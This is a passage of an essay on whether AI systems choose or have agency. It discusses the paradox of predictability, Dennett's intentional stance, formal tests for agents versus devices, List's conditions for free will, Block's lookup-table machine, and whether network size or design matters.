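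Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put this as an equation. The prediction $P$ has to equal the action $A$, but the device makes $A$ equal to not-$P$, so a correct prediction would require $P = \text{not-}P$, which is impossible. More knowledge or a faster computer won't help. For other devices, a correct prediction may be possible:

| Forecast shown | Contrary device prints | Obedient device prints | Device that ignores forecasts prints |
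|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three devices are equally deterministic, but no forecast is right for the contrary device, either forecast is right for the obedient one, and only a forecast of 1 is right for the one that ignores forecasts.

The difficulty comes from having to show the forecast to the device. If one forecaster tells Ismael's box "green", a second forecaster who overhears can write "red" in a sealed envelope and be right. Rummens and Cuypers therefore distinguish between predictions made outside the universe and predictions made inside it. An outside observer could in principle predict everything in a deterministic universe, but a forecast made inside it is an event that can affect the outcome it predicts.

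Ismael gives another reason why nobody inside the universe could predict everything. However many facts a forecaster collects, they don't settle what happens next unless she also knows that nothing else, such as an undetected asteroid, could interfere.

In the 1960s, philosophers debated whether such cases show something special about people. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines someone who wants to prove a forecaster wrong, knows everything the forecaster knows, and can do the same calculations. She can work out the forecast without hearing it, then do something else. Scriven concludes that however much psychologists learn, they will never predict all of a person's behaviour, though exact laws might still explain it afterwards. Rummens and Cuypers reply that in a deterministic universe the full information determines what she will do, and that an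 outside observer could infer it. The forecaster can't infer it, because she would repeat his reasoning and act against it.

Donald MacKay argued that a person's choice remains "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, even if her brain is deterministic. Suppose a scientist predicts her choice, writes it down and puts the note in a drawer. If she read the note and believed it, her brain would be in a different state, and the prediction might no longer be correct. MacKay thought a prediction is true only if it would still be correct after she read and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers find this implausible, since whether an event happens often depends on what came before it. If she never opens the drawer and does what the scientist predicted, it seems odd to deny that the prediction was true.

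Alvin Goldman, in *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968), considered someone who reads a book containing a complete and correct account of his life. This involves no contradiction if he always happens to do what the book says, as the obedient device does. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book is possible, but consider it a freak case of no philosophical importance.

Philosophers still debate what the paradox of predictability means for human freedom. *The Paradox of Predictability* (Ismael, 2016) treats the ability to act against any announced prediction as a kind of freedom. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) argues that the paradox doesn't help to reconcile free will with determinism. But acting against forecasts is useless as a test for agency, because a box with two lamps can pass it. Even Scriven says that the motive to falsify predictions "is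 a simple matter to program".

People can also go along with a prediction, as List might if his friends told him he was going to order juice. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they learn about. A box with a switch on the back, set to "contrary" or "obedient", could also defy or follow a prediction. The difference, if there is one, is that List's reasons determine whether he goes along with the prediction, while the box does what whoever set the switch wanted.

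### Random to everyone without the seed

The forecast-defying program is unpredictable only to someone who has to show it the forecast, while a pseudorandom generator can be unpredictable to everyone who doesn't know its seed.

A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12. These look fairly random at first, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the sequence repeats after 16 steps.

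Generators designed to protect secrets are much better at hiding such patterns. One with a seed of 256 binary digits has about $10^{77}$ possible seeds. A computer that tried a trillion every second would need more than $10^{57}$ years to try half of them. Cryptographers know of no practical shortcut for the best generators, although they haven't proved that there isn't one. But anyone who has the seed and the program can calculate every number in advance, without the measurement error that ruins forecasts of the logistic map.

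If the owner of a pseudorandom number generator tells a colleague the seed, the colleague can predict its output from then on. The generator hasn't changed, so its earlier unpredictability can't have been a sign that it was choosing its numbers. The same applies to the numbers a chatbot's software uses to draw tokens.

### Lovelace, Turing and surprise

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what we know how to order it to do. People still make this objection when someone claims a computer has been creative.

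Turing answered the objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. To the version that says a machine can never take us by surprise, he replied that machines surprised him very often, largely because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection depended on the mistaken idea that once we know a fact, we immediately see everything that follows from it. Rule 30 illustrates the mistake. Wolfram knew the whole rule, but at first he assumed that it would produce a simple pattern.

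Turing expected critics to say that his surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. That is a fair point, but it also shows that surprise proves little about its cause, since a shopper can be surprised by the total on a till without thinking the till is original.

Turing's reply succeeds against the claim that a program can do only what its programmers foresaw. But if "originate" means having aims or ideas of one's own, his surprise at what machines do doesn't show that they can originate anything. Lovelace could have accepted that the Engine would sometimes surprise Babbage and still have said that it was only carrying out his orders.

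Mathematicians faced a similar question in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called this a colossal shock and had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. When researchers analyzed the proof, they found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together before. They had to read the proof to learn this, because their surprise didn't show how original it was.

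Even a completely new idea wouldn't show that the system that produced it had chosen anything. Natural selection produced the first eyes without intending to.

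## Tests that look for the best explanation of behaviour

Successfully predicting a system may be better evidence that it chooses than failing to predict it, depending on how we make the prediction. Suppose a woman texts her brother that she'll meet him off the 6.15 train. He can predict that she'll be on the platform without knowing anything about her muscles, or even whether she'll walk or drive. If the main road is closed, he can predict that she'll take another one. He only needs to know what she wants and what she believes about the trains and roads.

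The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) explains that he distinguished it from two others. In the physical stance, we predict a system's behaviour from its physical properties, as we do with a falling stone. In the design stance, we rely on what its designer built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, we ascribe beliefs and desires to the system and work out what would make sense for it to do. List quotes Dennett's view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system, that is, an agent.

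Under Dennett's test, a system counts as an agent when ascribing goals to it predicts its behaviour better than other methods do, or with much less effort. This reverses the argument from unpredictability, which treats a failed prediction as evidence of choice. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second without ascribing goals to the moon, so their success isn't evidence that the moon is an agent.

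### A dot that follows a target

Suppose a dot on a screen makes 20 moves, each to the left or the right, while a target keeps shifting from one side of it to the other. We can compare two hypotheses. On the goal hypothesis, the dot is trying to reach the target and moves toward it with a probability of 0.9 each time, which allows for some mistakes. On the coin hypothesis, the probability is 0.5. If $k$ of the 20 moves are toward the target, the odds in favour of the goal are

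$$\frac{0.9^k \times 0.1^{20-k}}{0.5^{20}} = 1.8^k \times 0.2^{20-k}$$

Each move toward the target multiplies the odds by 1.8, and each move away divides them by 5.

| Moves toward the target | Odds |
|---|---|
| 18 | about 1,570 to 1 for the goal |
| 15 | about 2 to 1 for the goal |
| 14 | about 4 to 1 for the coin |
| 10 | about 27,000 to 1 for the coin |

The dot in the last row is the hardest to predict, and its unpredictability is evidence against its having this goal. The odds assume that we had no opinion beforehand. Someone who thought that only one dot in 1,000 follows a target should put the probability that a dot is following one at only about 61% after seeing it make 18 moves toward the target.

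The target has to shift, because if it stayed on the right, a dot that always moved right would do just as well. But even a shifting target doesn't rule out every other explanation. If the target were a piece of iron and the dot a magnet on a slightly sticky surface, the magnet could easily make 18 moves out of 20 toward the iron. Our calculation compared the goal only with a coin, so it would favour the goal by 1,570 to 1, even though the magnet has no goal. A magnet hypothesis that also gave each move toward the iron a probability of 0.9 would predict the moves exactly as well as the goal hypothesis, so the odds between the two would stay at 1 to 1 however long we watched.

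Researchers have tried to deal with the magnet both by comparing the explanation based on a goal with a wider range of mechanical explanations, and by changing the situation so that the magnet and the agent would behave differently.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take the first approach. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule for which outputs follow which inputs. They describe it as an agent by giving a goal and working out which actions would best achieve it. Before observing anything, they give each kind of description a probability of one half. Afterwards,

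$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals considered, and $M_d$ is the same average over the device rules. The averages can give more weight to simpler descriptions.

They discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can play well by reacting to the current position, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly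 of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this test, a device could respond only to what was in the cell directly in front of it and to its own last move. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and usually took a shortest path to it.

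| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The test also classified wall-following as the behaviour of a device, although an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls. A rule such as "turn right when there's a wall in front" explains this path much better than a goal of reaching any of the balloons.

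On the random path, the probability of an agent fell from 50% to 8%. Both kinds of description did worse there than simply giving each of the four directions a one-in-four chance at every step. So an observer who used this method would take the triangle's unpredictable path as evidence against an agent.

The result depends on which descriptions the observer includes. In one run, the triangle headed for a balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to another. When the researchers considered only agents with fixed goals, describing the triangle as a device explained this path better than describing it as an agent. When they also allowed agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent description explained the same path far better.

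The method would also still call a magnet an agent if the magnet slid straight across open floor to the magenta balloon, because none of the devices in the experiment could react to a balloon on the other side of the grid. We could add magnets to the list of devices, but we might leave out some other mechanism.

In theory, the list could include every rule a computer can follow, but no real computer could work through them all. Orseau and colleagues point out another difficulty, which is that one of those rules would be a general planning program with a goal attached. If we can describe something as an agent, we can therefore also describe it as a device by adding a description of the planner, which has a fixed length. They suggest also counting the computing time a description needs, or taking account of the observer's own limits and background knowledge. They accept that the resulting probability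 is subjective, and that two observers may reasonably disagree about the same system.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop it, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. The paper also objects that the description of a single choice between two options is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

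They therefore define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. We can apply this to the dot by reversing its steering, so that a push to the left moves it to the right. A person at the controls would soon notice and push the other way. A magnet attached to the lever would keep pushing toward the iron and so steer the dot away from it.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between a left square and a right square. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it aims for only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. If it aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. An experimenter can change the position of the cheese or the effect of the ice.

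| Situation | Chance of cheese if it aims right | Chance if it aims left |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually on the right, mouse usually goes where it aims | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese usually on the left | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese usually on the right, mouse usually slips the other way | 30% | 70% |

The last row is the most informative, because a mouse that has learned about the ice will aim away from the cheese to reach it. Something merely pulled toward cheese would never do this.

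The experimenter can also test what the mouse is after by handing out the cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting its aim to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these comparisons into a procedure for finding the agents in a system and their goals. They prove that the procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that every agent always does whatever best serves its goal. Real mice make mistakes, so an experimenter would have to allow for them.

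The mouse must also be able to find out about a change, for example through repeated trials. Simple machines can't do this. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different program if actions had different results, but they generally don't count the finished program, because its settings no longer change.

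A finished language model is a harder case. Its settings don't change during a conversation either, but its input can include information that the world has changed. Suppose a model that manages someone's files reads that the delete command now moves files to an archive, where the owner can easily recover them. If the model then uses the command more readily, it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without further training. Only experiments can show how reliably models do this.

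Even a very simple device can adapt in some sense. Someone could give a thermostat a sensor that detects whether the unit is heating or cooling, and a table with four lines:

| Room | Unit | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| too cold | heats | on |
| too cold | cools | off |
| too warm | heats | off |
| too warm | cools | on |

This thermostat would act differently if someone rewired the unit, so it seems to pass the test that the ordinary one fails. But we could also say that it has one fixed rule with two inputs, and that the rule never changed. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables we include in our model of a system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises this as arbitrary. In its example, which has the same structure as the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent only if the model has separate variables for things like the slipperiness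 of the ice, even though the models with and without them are essentially the same. The paper instead proposes measuring goal-directedness as a matter of degree, according to how well a goal predicts what a system does.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues think no definition can avoid this kind of dependence. They start from a common account of agency: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that we can't judge whether a system has any one of these properties without first making a decision of our own. They call the set of these decisions a reference frame.

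To explain the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. We could likewise draw a program's boundary around its whole network and its random number generator, or only around the last few layers of the network. If we include the generator in a language model's boundary, the system itself varies its answers. If we leave it out, the system always computes the same probabilities for the same text, and something else picks the word.

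A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't. But what counts as the source of an action depends on which possible causes we include. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton's result that whether a model contains an agent can depend on the choice of variables.

They consider goals the most important of the four. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting has the goal of giving that setting. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known that any behaviour is consistent with being equally indifferent to every outcome, because nothing an indifferent system did could be a mistake. To exclude such useless explanations, we need some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. For adaptation, we need to decide which changes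 in behaviour count, as with the thermostat and its four-line table.

Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument, not a formal proof. It is convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't make agency a matter of opinion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 150 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both speeds are facts, whether or not anyone knows them. Similarly, once we have said what we mean by the thermostat and by adapting, it is a fact that the ordinary thermostat won't adapt to the rewired heater.

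Their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is more worrying. If every frame were equally good, a rock would be an agent in some frame, and asking whether a chatbot is one would be pointless. They do say that researchers need principles for choosing between frames, and suggest Dennett's idea as one of them, which would have us prefer the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations. This would exclude the frame in which a rock wants to convince people it is a rock, because ascribing that goal to it predicts nothing that physics doesn't. But which explanation is best may depend on the observer.

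### List's three conditions

List applies Dennett's method to free will. He says a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
3. Causal control: those beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

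An adult who signs a contract in ordinary circumstances meets all three, while a sleepwalker who knocks over a vase doesn't.

List explains causal control with the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. If he hadn't intended to, he wouldn't have raised it. If he'd had the same intention in slightly different circumstances, he would still have raised it. His intention explains the action better than the exact state of his brain cells does, because he would also have raised his arm if a few cells had been in another state. For an AI system, we'd have to find out whether its actions change systematically with its goals and representations, or whether we can explain them only from the details of the algorithm.

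List thinks the second condition more or less follows from the first. When political scientists explain someone's vote by her preferences, they assume that she could have voted for other parties. We also usually want to know why a system did one thing instead of another, for example why a self-driving car didn't stop at a junction. But we can mention options in an explanation without showing that they were really open. For that, List relies on his view that a deterministic system can still have alternatives at the level of agency, which his critics dispute.

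Some people doubt that language models meet even the first condition. A model may give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs and only produces text that statistically fits the input. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, just as they help people find their way. A system trained only to predict well might therefore have acquired them. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether it did is largely an empirical question, which seems right.

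Others object that most AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. A self-driving car, for example, stays where it is until a passenger gives it a destination. List replies that such a system may be an agent while it is active, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent while its agency is dormant. A human taxi driver also waits for a passenger to name a destination, and we still think he makes choices on the way.

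List recommends attributing free will to a system only when viewing it as making choices is clearly the better explanation of its behaviour. He argues that this is often the case for people, because we could hardly explain anything in economics, history or law without viewing them this way. A chess computer considers the possible moves and plays the one that scores best, so we can describe it as choosing. But List thinks we can explain its behaviour equally well by describing it as a deterministic system in which each position leads to exactly one next position. Similarly, we can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but a mechanical explanation is enough.

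### A Minecraft player and a fictional drone

In 2025, the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applied these conditions to Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela argues that the "best (and only viable)" way to explain what they do is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He concludes that they have functional free will, meaning that we need to assume they have free will to understand and predict them. He doesn't claim that they are conscious or that their intentions alter physical chains of causes.

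List is more cautious and says he aims to offer a way to answer the question, not to show that current systems have free will. He also rejects the phrase "functional free will" because it might suggest a lesser kind. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, for both people and machines.

The fictional drone can only illustrate what the conditions would require. It can't be evidence about any real machine, because its inventor decides what it does. Voyager is real, and ascribing goals to it surely helps us predict its behaviour. If it has decided to make an iron pickaxe, we can expect it to look for iron. But calling this the "only viable" explanation is a very strong claim. The people who build such agents give them separate parts for memory, planning and carrying out plans, and can explain much of what the agents do by how these parts pass information to one another. A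 test like the one with the mouse would be more convincing than the claim that no other explanation will do. Experimenters could change the game's rules so that tools needed different materials, let Voyager discover this for itself, and see whether it made new plans for the same goals.

Martela also draws conclusions about responsibility. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* quotes him as saying that AI is "getting closer and closer to being an adult" and increasingly has to make moral decisions. List's conditions don't support the comparison with an adult, because List thinks great apes plausibly meet them too. He also thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought.

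### Whether the observer's limits come back in

After excluding the chess computer and the thermostat, List adds that if an AI system is so complex that non-intentional explanations are "practically infeasible", we could attribute free will to it as we do to people. This is the most doubtful part of his argument, because what is feasible depends on who is explaining the system and with what tools. A system might then lose its free will without changing, simply because somebody had written better software for analysing it, which would be an odd result.

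Part of the problem is how much List requires of an explanation. In a draft from late 2024, List asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an agent. The abstract of the 2025 version requires only "good explanatory reasons". This standard is easier to meet, but the problem remains, because an observer who understands less may have good reasons that a better-informed one lacks.

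List answers that a good explanation is evidence of agency but doesn't define it. Dennett sometimes treats it as the definition, and List thinks many people would find that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. List compares a good explanation to his driving licence, which is evidence that he can drive but doesn't make him able to. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity would still exist if nobody had thought of it. If someone found a simple mechanical explanation for an AI system's behaviour, we would have less reason to believe that the system was an agent, but the discovery wouldn't change whether it was one.

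This is a good account of what agency is. It allows observers to be wrong, and it doesn't make a system's free will depend on how fast their computers are. But it doesn't show that the lack of a practicable mechanical explanation is good evidence of agency. Nobody can explain the bottom figure in the inherited spreadsheet from its formulas, and that is no reason to think the spreadsheet has desires. List would point out that we can't explain the figure by desires either. That's true, but then the evidence comes from the success of the intentional explanation, and the failure of the others adds very little. Similarly, if a fire destroys the files on every guest but one, the detective has no more evidence against the remaining guest than he had before.

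List has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the limits of what observers know or can calculate. Scientists who could calculate the motion of every atom in a restaurant might predict that a customer will order juice. But if they wanted to know what would make him order wine instead, the most useful answer would still be a change in his preferences, because that would have the same effect across countless different arrangements of atoms. The intentional explanation is then better even for observers who have a complete physical one.

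This argument also supports saying that the chess computer chooses, which is a problem for List. Suppose the computer gives up a knight because keeping it would have meant losing the queen. An engineer who has read every line of the code might well give that explanation too, and could use it to predict the program's moves in many other positions. List's alternative is a rule that determines the next position from the current one. But there are far too many positions to write out, so in practice we have to state the rule by describing how the program scores its moves. He admits in a footnote that someone might then say we haven't really eliminated the language of choice.

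The thermostat is different, because its whole rule fits in one sentence and talking about what it wants doesn't help us predict anything more. List also accepts that agency can be richer or narrower. He could therefore keep excluding the thermostat while counting the chess program as a very narrow agent whose only goal is to win at chess.

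## Whether large networks differ in kind from simple programs

A chess program may be a very narrow agent, while a thermostat probably isn't one. Yet both follow simple instructions, and the most obvious difference is that the chess program has more of them. This suggests an argument that no machine chooses, however large it is, because if a short program doesn't choose anything, a longer one only does more of the same.

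### The continuity argument

This program has two lines:

```
n = int(input())
print("high" if n > 10 else "low")
```

It prints "high" for a whole number above 10 and "low" for any other, and nobody thinks it chooses between the two words. The argument continues from there:

1. The two-line program chooses nothing.
2. If a program chooses nothing, one more simple instruction won't make it choose.
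3. A large network is a program with a great many simple instructions.
4. So even the largest network chooses nothing.

The claim about one more instruction is hard to deny, because nobody could point to the instruction that turns a program into a chooser. But the same reasoning would prove that there are no heaps of sand. One grain isn't a heap, and adding one grain never makes a heap, so a million grains aren't a heap either. It would also prove that a four-year-old never becomes an adult, since no single second makes her one. Hardly any philosophers conclude that there are no heaps, but they have argued about this puzzle since ancient Greece and still disagree about where the mistake is.

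The argument also applies to brains. Roughly, a nerve cell adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total is high enough. One cell can't choose, and adding one more wouldn't change that, so by this reasoning a human brain, with about 86 billion nerve cells, can't choose either. The argument also runs backwards. An adult can choose, and losing one cell wouldn't take that ability away, so someone with a single cell left could still choose. The same reasoning therefore leads to contradictory conclusions.

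Someone might accept that people never choose anything, but then the argument doesn't show that machines are different from people. They might instead say that cells are alive and instructions aren't. That could be a good reason to treat the two differently, but it's a new argument that doesn't depend on the program's size.

Instructions are also less alike than grains of sand. A computer that carries out a thousand simple instructions once each, from top to bottom, will finish, but it will run forever if we add "go back to the beginning" at the end. So one more instruction can sometimes make a difference in kind, though this doesn't show that any instruction produces choice.

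None of this proves that large networks choose. A million grains spread one deep over a tabletop don't make a heap, because a heap depends on how the grains are arranged as well as how many there are. Likewise, a network's size alone doesn't show that it chooses, because the arrangement of its parts also matters.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Another argument that size makes no difference is that a network of any size only maps inputs to outputs. Keshet's case against language models depends partly on this claim. It's true in one sense, since for any text the network gives a probability for each possible next token. But a person can be described the same way. For everything that could happen to a woman between breakfast and lunch, there is something she would do, or a probability for each thing she might do. A complete list of these would describe her as mapping inputs to outputs,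 but she would still make choices, such as what to eat for lunch.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used an imaginary machine to show what such a description leaves out. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team recording every one in which the second person's replies are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the team might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. Each time the user answers, the machine searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

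The machine could handle any one-hour conversation, and because of the random pick, its users couldn't predict what it would say. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man appears to play brilliant chess, but all the skill comes from the grandmasters. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

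Block thinks a machine that people have programmed would still have intelligence of its own if it had general methods for learning and solving problems, just as a child's intelligence isn't her parents'. He also thinks Martians with mental processes very different from ours could be intelligent, as long as their processing had a certain "richness". He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is. One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine in Block's argument is shown to be unintelligent by its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

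Block was writing about intelligence, but his point also applies to choice, and a much smaller machine is enough to show it. A game of noughts and crosses can reach 5,478 different positions. One program looks ahead from the current position and compares where the possible moves lead. Another looks up its moves in a table of what the first program would play. They play identically, so the same input-output description fits both. If we change the rules so that three in a row loses, we can swap the first program's scores for winning and losing, and it will play the new game perfectly. The second program needs a new table. Only the first program represents where a move would lead, and the input-output description leaves out this difference.

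A language model can't be a table like Block's. If a user could choose from just 1,000 sentences on each of 20 turns, there would be $1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$ possible conversations. Even a very large model has perhaps a few trillion settings, so it has to work out most of its replies. Many of its sentences are also new, so we can't credit them to a particular author as Block credits the pun.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* describes a language model's answers as statistical recombinations of the texts in its training data. Like Keshet's appeal to statistics, this description doesn't establish whether the network compares outcomes, as the noughts-and-crosses program does, or only produces words that usually follow one another.

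### Unreadable programs

Large networks are also much harder to read than short programs. We can test whether this makes them different in kind by changing how a system is organised without making it any easier to read.

Suppose an engineer randomly shuffles the numerical settings of a trained language model. The shuffled network is the same size as the original, contains the same numbers and does the same amount of arithmetic. Nobody can understand either network by reading its numbers. But the shuffled one answers questions with gibberish and pursues no goal. Training usually starts from random settings, so a large network is already opaque at that point, even though it isn't trying to do anything.

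The shuffled network's random settings explain why it produces gibberish, but not why it printed "teapot" rather than "Tuesday". We have the same sort of general explanation for a trained network, which writes sensible text because training adjusted its settings until it did.

The amount of calculation in a large network doesn't show that it is an agent either. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) estimates that a person working 40 hours a week, at ten seconds per operation, would need about 500 million years to do the arithmetic that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, uses to summarise a short essay. The paper uses this estimate to question Searle's thought experiment, in which a man alone in a room answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Our intuitions about one man in a room may not hold for a calculation that large. This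 is a fair warning against being too sure that nothing is going on in a large network. But the shuffled network would require just as much arithmetic, and its output would be gibberish.

We can also make a system unreadable without changing what it does. Here are two versions of a thermostat's program:

```
heating = temperature < 20
heating = (1048575 >> temperature) & 1
```

Both versions turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise, for whole-number temperatures from 0 up. In binary, the number in the second version is twenty 1s in a row. The program shifts the row one place to the right for each degree and looks at the last digit, which is 1 until the row runs out. Some software companies use tools that disguise whole programs in this way, so that competitors can't easily copy them. Such a tool could turn the thermostat's one line into thousands that nobody could follow without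 giving the thermostat any goals.

Suppose instead that a language model books people's travel, and researchers work out what each of its parameters does. The model would still look for a later train when the first one was full, so it would keep any agency it had, just as mice would still want cheese if we had a complete theory of their brains.

Understanding a system could still show that it was never an agent. Spectators might take Block's chess player for a genius until they noticed that he was copying moves.

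### What changes with size and what changes with design

The way a system is organised might make it an agent, even if its length and unreadability do not. A working agent can differ from a simple program in at least five ways, none of which depends on size alone.

| Feature | A small system that has it | A much larger system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Two logic gates wired in a loop | A million logic gates in a row |
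| Feedback from consequences | A thermostat | A language model answering a single question |
| A learned internal model | A toy robot that learns the layout of one room | A chess program whose programmers wrote its model of the game |
| Comparison of represented outcomes | A noughts-and-crosses program that looks ahead | Block's machine |
| Revision of goals for a reason | No clear example | The strongest chess program |

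A logic gate is a tiny circuit whose output depends on its current inputs. A row of gates, however long, keeps no trace of an input after that input changes. But two suitable gates that each feed their output into the other can store a 0 or a 1 for as long as the power is on. So whether a system has memory depends on its wiring, and its size determines how much it can store. A trained language model doesn't store a conversation in its settings, so the software has to supply the earlier text each time. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

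Whether a system gets feedback also depends on its design. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the room warms up and the thermostat receives a new reading. A language model that answers a single question is far more complicated, but it receives no information about what the user did with the answer. The model does get feedback if ordinary software lets it run code and returns the error message.

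A network needs both design and size to learn an internal model. Somebody has to set up the learning procedure, and a larger network can usually learn more from it. Measurement is needed to tell whether language models have learned something about the world or only which words go together.

A program of a few dozen lines can compare outcomes in noughts and crosses. In a larger game such as chess, a more powerful computer can look further ahead. Barandiaran and Almendros describe methods in which a language model writes out several plans, judges them and follows the best. Developers now train some models, known as reasoning models, to do much of this without special instructions.

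Revising goals is the least clear case. A one-line program can overwrite its goal with a random one, but a lawyer who gives up law because she finds it dull is judging her goal by something else she cares about. If there's a train strike, a language model that books travel can look for a coach instead, but this changes only the means to its final goal. There seems to be no reason why making a network larger would by itself let it question that goal.

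So whether a system has one of these features depends mostly on its design, while its size determines how much of the feature it has. Trained networks complicate this, because nobody designs their inner workings in detail. A large network may learn a method that a small one has no room for, perhaps even a way of comparing outcomes that no programmer wrote. Size would then matter because it allows the network to be organised differently.

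### Whether an agent needs goals of its own

People disagree about which of these features matter. *AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that AI systems lack agency, partly because people set the systems' purposes from outside. It adds that the manufacturer modifies a system that doesn't do its job, as we would expect with a tool.

But people often act on goals that someone else gave them. If the head chef tells a trainee to make soup for forty, the trainee still chooses the vegetables, even if the chef corrects him later. He can have the goal even though it came from her. The paper's claim that AI systems contain no internal representation of their situation is more serious, because a system couldn't be an agent without one. But the fact that someone else set a system's goals isn't evidence that it lacks such a representation.

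Barandiaran and Almendros give a more developed reason for requiring goals of one's own. They think an agent has to meet three conditions:

1. Individuality: it produces or sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
2. Normativity: its own continued existence determines what is good or bad for it.
3. Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of what it does, and doesn't merely react.

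A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own parts and membrane, sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without food, and it adjusts its swimming accordingly. A language model doesn't meet the first two, because people maintain it and set its targets, and nothing happens to it if it gets an answer wrong. It partly meets the condition about being a source when software lets it act on its own earlier output, but Barandiaran and Almendros think this isn't enough without the other two.

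A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger isn't looking after itself in the way a bacterium does. With a flat battery it is still a vacuum cleaner and will work again once someone charges it, whereas a starved bacterium disintegrates. Barandiaran and Almendros think that, besides staying alive, people sustain an identity made up of habits and interests, such as being a philosopher who wants to write a good paper.

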